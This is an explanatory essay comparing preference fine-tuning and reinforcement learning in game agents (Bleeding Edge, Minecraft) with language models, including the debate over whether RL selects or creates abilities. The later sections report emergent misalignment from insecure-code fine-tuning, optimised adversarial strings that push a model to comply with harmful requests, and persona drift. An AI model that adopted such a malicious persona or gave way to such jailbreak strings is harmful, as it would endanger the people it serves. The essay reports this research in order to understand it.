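π*(τ) ∝ p_agent(τ) × p_human(τ) / p_agent(τ) = p_human(τ)

The best policy reproduces the human mixture, with every style in its original proportion. If 70% of the recorded players are cautious and 30% are speedrunners, the agent should be cautious in 70% of its runs. To get an achievement hunter, a developer would have to supply recordings of achievement hunters only. The developer then chooses the style by selecting the recordings, as in supervised fine-tuning.

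Liu and colleagues don't train with this KL penalty, so the formula describes the information in their labels but doesn't predict exactly what their agents will do. When they simply replaced the game's reward with the learned one, the agent often lost skills it already had. They therefore moved gradually from the game's reward to the learned one, and measured the learned reward relative to the agent's original behaviour so that training concentrated on what the agent had yet to learn. ALIGN-GAP matched the target preferences better than other fine-tuning methods on 17 of 21 tasks, which included Atari games and movement tasks for simulated bodies. The Atari tasks are more relevant here, because it is hard to say what a human playing style would be for a simulated body.

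Making an agent more human and making it do what people prefer are separate aims. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) proves that if a model already behaves exactly as people do, training it on any preference reward moves it away from human behaviour, unless the reward is the same for everything people do. A model that starts elsewhere reaches human behaviour only if the reward supplies exactly the correction it needs, as the ideal ALIGN-GAP score does. There is no reason to expect this of ordinary preferences, and in three datasets the paper found no consistent evidence that they pointed towards human behaviour.

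A reward for human-like play would suit a designer who wants a team of agents to use all three jumppads as people would. It would undo the work of a designer who wants every agent to take the left jumppad, because human players as a group don't do that.

### Adjusting a goal instead of the agent

Zhao and colleagues tuned the goal vectors of frozen Minecraft agents using preferences, which in their method can come from a person marking each run as good or bad or from the game's rewards. They used the game's rewards for their 17 main tasks. They generally left out tasks without a usable reward, such as building, but tested one subjective task, climbing, separately. Their results therefore show what the method can do with reliable labels, and a designer's labels would be less reliable.

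The method would suit human judges because it needs few runs, about a hundred per round. The test runs last at most 200 steps, or ten seconds. If the training runs are as short, a person could watch a whole round in about 17 minutes.

Preference tuning may also save designers from searching for the right instruction. Zhao and colleagues started with five different prompts for collecting wood, and after tuning, every one beat the best prompt a person had picked. The gains were less dependable elsewhere. STEVE-1's average improvement fell from 82% to 37% when the surroundings changed, and its success rate on one task dropped from 2.9% to 1.0% after tuning.

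Because the agent stays frozen, learning a new task cannot overwrite an old one. The researchers store one vector for each task and load it when they need it. A studio could try storing one vector for cautious play and another for aggressive play, though that would work only if the frozen agent can already play both ways and different goal vectors can represent the two styles.

### What people's labels cost in accuracy

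*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots with labels from a program and with labels from people, which gives an estimate of how much results based on automatic labels would fall with human ones. The average score was 78.6 with the program's labels and 75.5 with human labels. Most of the loss came from a two-legged walker, whose score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one dataset, while a one-legged hopper did slightly better with human labels.

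A drop of about 4% is encouraging for Jelley and colleagues, who used a program in place of a designer. But these robots had objective tasks, such as opening a door, and the program and the people were judging the same thing. No program can provide the reference score for something subjective, such as how scenic a waterfall is.

People who judge gameplay may be trying to teach something other than a high score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the rewards learned from human preferences failed to match the game's score in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game full of traps, the person tried to discourage dying, which the game's score does not punish. The agent became passive, and an agent that hardly moves avoids most deaths. The person presumably wanted it to explore carefully, so the labels expressed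 a real preference but left out part of the intention behind it.

### Unclear choices and disagreement

BASALT's judges could also call a comparison a draw, and did so in 28% of comparisons for the cave, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% each for the animal pen and the house. A draw is one judge's opinion that two attempts are equally good, so these figures don't measure how much the judges' tastes differed. Every judge may agree on a draw if neither agent builds anything like a house, and two judges who confidently choose opposite winners disagree completely without producing a draw.

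Milani and colleagues attribute the higher draw rates to attempts that were hard to tell apart. In the previous year's competition, 80% of answers were draws. The agents had improved by 2022, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to a crowdsourcing site, so they could not be sure why the rate fell. They did not publish how often judges agreed with each other.

A draw is a weak label for training. It suggests that the two runs deserve similar scores, but it doesn't show which way to change the agent. At a draw rate of 44%, a designer who made 100 comparisons would pick a winner in only 56.

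One person's feedback can also be inconsistent. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave feedback on agents playing a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The same person often gave very different feedback on moments in the same run that looked nearly identical. Attention, reaction time and shifting standards could all cause this.

A studio could tell such inconsistency from a real difference in taste by showing the same pair of runs to one judge twice and to several judges once. If a judge often reverses their choice, the pair is unclear or the judge is unreliable. If judges repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, they are using different standards. The Playhouse data could rarely be used for this, because each game had only 1.2 raters on average.

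The difference matters because training can turn a small majority into near-uniform behaviour. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a direct route, 40% prefer a winding one, and the agent initially takes each half the time. The Bradley–Terry loss sets the gap between the two scores at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the KL formula, the agent's odds of taking the direct route become:

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

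With β at 1, the agent takes the direct route 60% of the time, matching the split among the judges. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that to about 98%, so the agent rarely plays the way two in five judges preferred, even though the reward model represented the vote accurately. The labels don't determine which value of β is right.

The studio therefore needs to decide who defines "the intended behaviour". If one designer is responsible for a character, the studio can train on that designer's choices and treat other people's as advice. If several tastes are legitimate, it can train a separate reward or goal vector for each one. Pooling the comparisons makes sense when the judges want the same thing and differ only in how accurately they recognise it.

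## Where the comparison with language models holds and where it fails

The same training stages can affect game agents and language models differently. A game agent gets less information about whom to imitate than a language model does, its mistakes do more damage, and its practice takes more resources. Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning does to language models, so the comparison can't establish what it does to game agents.

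### How much an opening reveals

A language model can infer a lot about a writer from a short piece of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a pretrained model as able to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers can get a basic assistant from such a model without further training by putting the user's request into a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant, because a helpful reply is then the most likely continuation.

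*R²A* (2026) expresses this with a formula much like the one for a mixture of players:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

Here x is the task and the conversation so far, p is a written description of a persona, and z is the persona the model adopts. q gives the weight of each persona, and P gives the behaviour that follows from that persona.

A game agent without an instruction input can use only the recent frames to infer what kind of player it should imitate. An expert and a novice who start at the same point with the same character see nearly the same picture, so the agent has to distinguish them by how they move. In text, a single phrase can be strong evidence. If 30% of writers are experts, and experts use a phrase 100 times as often as novices, seeing that phrase raises the probability that the writer is an expert from 30% to 98%. For gameplay, suppose that 30% of players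 are experts and that an expert is 1.1 times as likely as a novice to produce each tenth of a second of play. If those steps were independent, the 32 steps in the Bleeding Edge agent's memory would raise the probability to 90%. But a player's stick position changes little from one step to the next, and if the 32 steps contain only three independent pieces of evidence, the probability rises to 36%.

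In text, a single opening word can affect a model's accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a small language model and to a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model usually began with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement from training.

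The contrast is partly a matter of design. You can tell quite well how someone is playing from a sniper rifle on screen, and agents such as STEVE-1 accept a goal that works like a prompt. But the Bleeding Edge test could not measure how much can be learned from earlier play, because the agent started every run with an empty memory. Researchers could fill that memory with three seconds of expert or novice play and compare what the agent does next.

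### Mistakes and the cost of practice

Language models also have to continue from their own mistakes, and one early choice can redirect an answer just as it can redirect a run through a game. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced about 4% of the base model's tokens with ones the trained model preferred. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217 because each replacement affected everything the base model generated after it.

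When a language model writes a wrong sentence, the problem it is solving doesn't change. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a base model's answer to a question about how many residents of a town own four things. The model calculates a negative number of residents, starts again, reaches a plainly false equation, and gets the correct answer on its third attempt. A player who misses a jumppad may also recover, but by then the player is standing somewhere else and the opponents have moved.

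An agent in a live match can't pause the game to reconsider. Jelley and colleagues kept their network at 103 million parameters partly because a larger one would slow training and might be too slow to play in real time. A language model can usually take longer over a hard problem, and the trained model in the AIME experiment wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's.

Practice is also faster to collect in text. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues generated 1,024 answers per batch, eight for each of 128 problems, while the Bleeding Edge agent learned from 16 runs at a time. The console game had to run at normal speed to draw its pictures, so one machine would need more than 11 hours to make 1,024 ten-second attempts from each of the four starting points. More machines would shorten the wait, and a well-funded developer can collect far more practice, as OpenAI did with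 1.4 million Minecraft games. Language models that browse websites or operate software also have to wait for an environment to respond, so this difference is smaller for them.

### Equally good routes, and play that nobody wants

Jelley and colleagues tested whether training could select one acceptable route over others, not whether it could remove novice or malicious play. The training did remove nearly all the failed crossings, but many of those failures were probably not copied from novices.

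The Playhouse results are better evidence that human judgements can reduce errors. But none of the game experiments used human judgements to pick one competent style from several, and none was designed to remove malice.

Style is harder because it affects decisions throughout a match. Anyone can check at the end of a run whether an agent went left, but a cautious agent has to be cautious in hundreds of different situations. Malice is hard to identify because the same button presses can be fair play or sabotage. Standing in a doorway may block an enemy or trap a teammate. A reward model would have to detect who is affected, and perhaps whether the player intended the effect.

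Language models offer some evidence that training on one kind of behaviour can affect others. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. They argue that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Hidden flaws in code suggest a malicious character unless the prompt asked for them, in which case they suggest only an obedient one.

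The mixture formula suggests a similar effect in games. If the players who push teammates off ledges also sabotage them later, training an agent not to push could reduce the sabotage as well. Selecting players who go left could also make the agent more likely to do whatever else those players tend to do. The Bleeding Edge runs ended at the jumppad, so they could not show either effect. One test would be to compare how the agent fights and cooperates before and after the jumppad training.

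### Making existing answers more frequent

Under the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, training can only make the starting policy's existing behaviours more or less likely. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning does more than this in language models. Most of their experiments use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests.

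The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one try has risen from 5% to 45%, but with 100 tries it solves only one of the problems, while the base model would almost always solve both.

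Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models generally overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. The table shows one model's results on 821 test problems as its training continued.

| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
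| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 AIME problems, a base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's results. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 very hard problems from another set and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the problems.

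Their evidence that training stays within the base model's limits is mixed. When they compared six training algorithms on another 500 problems, every trained model solved more problems than the base model within 256 tries, though by at most 1.2 percentage points. They also argue that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but their evidence for this comes from answers to only two problems.

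Other experiments also favour selection. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled tries. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports substantial improvement in mathematics after training on a single problem. One problem contains very little new mathematics, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model.

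Training changes the model in a more specific way than making likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues raised the base model's probabilities to the fourth power and sampled from the result, but this gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Using the trained model's choices worked much better.

| How the answers were produced | Solved on one try |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
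| Same opening, with the base model's favourite token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

This is still compatible with selection. A reward favours a rare correct answer over a common wrong one, whereas taking the fourth power of their probabilities does the opposite. Where the two models' first choices differed, the base model may still have given the trained model's choice a reasonable probability.

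### Building new abilities from old ones

The evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities mostly concerns combining skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a language model can learn a new skill by combining ones it already has. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested this with up to 512 tries per problem. If the starting model had learned the component skills separately, the trained model stayed ahead of it even with many tries. If the starting model had already memorised the combined task, it matched the trained model by 32 tries, so reinforcement learning had only made existing answers more frequent.

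*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, for example, you can multiply 3 by 7 and add 5. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and with arrangements of operations they had not seen, though some arrangements remained difficult.

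Models that have learned separate skills cannot always combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after training but usually failed when a problem required two together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer ones only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this finding conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

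The reward can also determine whether a new ability appears. If a model never succeeds and only full success earns a reward, there is nothing to reinforce, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) overcame this problem on programming tasks that the starting model had failed on every try. The model was first rewarded for each test its program passed, then only for programs that passed them all. For about 450 training steps after the switch, it fully succeeded less than 1% of the time. By the end, the share of tasks it could solve had risen by nearly 100 percentage points.

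Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A base model may sometimes get each step of a long solution right and still almost never complete the solution, even in 1,024 tries. If training with rewards then makes each step reliable, it has selected every step from the model's existing behaviour and produced a complete solution that the model had almost never written before. This doesn't explain every disagreement, because *Select and Improve* and Yuan and colleagues also differ on when combination happens.

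The experiments also used fairly small models. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. Longer training could also change the results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that much of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were marked regardless of format, which the paper describes as a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

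### The diamond pickaxes

The Bleeding Edge result looks like selection, because the fine-tuned agent already went left in about 30% of runs. OpenAI's Minecraft agent is harder to explain this way, since it got no further than a crafting table before reinforcement learning but sometimes made a diamond pickaxe afterwards.

The videos the agent had copied probably included people mining diamonds and making the pickaxe. But proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes to make one from a new world, so few videos, if any, can have shown the whole sequence in ten minutes. The agent therefore probably hadn't learned a complete ten-minute run that further training could select. More plausibly, it learned the separate skills from people and combined them through practice, helped by a reward for each new item. This resembles the programming experiment, where credit for passing individual tests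 came before credit for a finished program.

Yue and colleagues suggest why games and text might differ. Agents that learn Go or Atari games from scratch can keep improving by exploring, but a language model has so many possible sentences to choose from that it needs pretraining to produce anything sensible, and pretraining then limits what it explores. They propose that training with repeated feedback from an environment could help overcome this limit. The Minecraft agent had both pretraining and this kind of feedback, so its success is consistent with their suggestion.

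The diamond pickaxe result does not prove that reinforcement learning created a wholly new behaviour. OpenAI did not run the untrained agent for another 1.4 million games to see whether it would make a diamond pickaxe by chance. Even if it never made one, each of the necessary actions could already have had a small probability.

### Whether the unwanted behaviour is still there

An agent that always goes left may have lost the ability to go right, or may still have it and almost never use it. Under the ideal formula, the old behaviour is only suppressed. If training has multiplied each run's probability by exp(r/β), starting from the new policy π* and using the opposite reward, −r, with the same β would restore the original mixture:

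π*(τ) × exp(−r(τ)/β) ∝ π₀(τ)

Real training offers no such guarantee, because the old behaviour may have become too rare to reinforce, or the network may have forgotten it.

Much of the evidence from language models points towards suppression. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model many personas and that later training mainly selects and refines one, the assistant. They cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature that became more active when narrow fine-tuning made the model broadly malicious. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The fine-tuning seems to have brought out a kind of character that the model could still represent after being trained as a helpful assistant.

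*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined this more directly. A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that goes with a trait, and adding it while the model writes strengthens that trait. Vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. Training suppressed the traits mainly during the direct preference optimisation stage. Written descriptions of a persona also keep their influence. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that in one model, OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect of these descriptions in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, although the effect of gender weakened.

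Assistant training can also fail without anyone retraining the model. Marks and colleagues describe near-nonsense strings that researchers optimised to make a model begin its reply to a harmful request with words of agreement. After that opening, the model tends to comply. They also cite a study in which emotional conversations caused models to drift from the assistant persona.

Adding a persona vector shows only that a network can express a trait when someone changes its internal activity, and the trait might never appear in ordinary use. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

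Some evidence also suggests a more lasting loss. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from one trained model, until its output was about as unpredictable as the base model's. Over many tries, it solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model. More random sampling should have recovered more of the missing solutions if they had only been slightly too unlikely to appear.

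In Bleeding Edge, the way the agent was trained makes part of the answer certain. Jelley and colleagues trained only the small network after the transformer during preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The agent works in two stages:

zₜ = f(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …) and π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …) = g(zₜ)

The transformer and image encoder, f, turn recent frames into 1,024 numbers, zₜ, and the small network, g, turns those numbers into action probabilities. Training changed only g, so the same frames produce the same zₜ before and after training, including any information about the right jumppad. A developer who had saved the old g could put it back and recover the earlier agent exactly.

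However, an agent can recognise the right-hand jumppad without being inclined to go there. The link between what the agent sees and which way it pushes the stick lies partly in g, which training overwrote. Once the agent always goes left, it may also never see the views that used to lead it right. The protection covers only these last two stages. Jelley and colleagues report no such restriction during supervised fine-tuning, so that stage could have altered the base agent's representations.

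Anecdotal cases of fine-tuned agents turning round at a wall hint that some older behaviour can survive fine-tuning. The researchers did not try to make a left-going agent go right again. One test would be to place it halfway along the right-hand route and see whether it continues. Another would be to reward it for going right and compare how many runs it and the agent from before the jumppad training each need to learn the route. Relearning could be slow even if f still contains everything necessary, because the agent would start with very poor coverage of that route.
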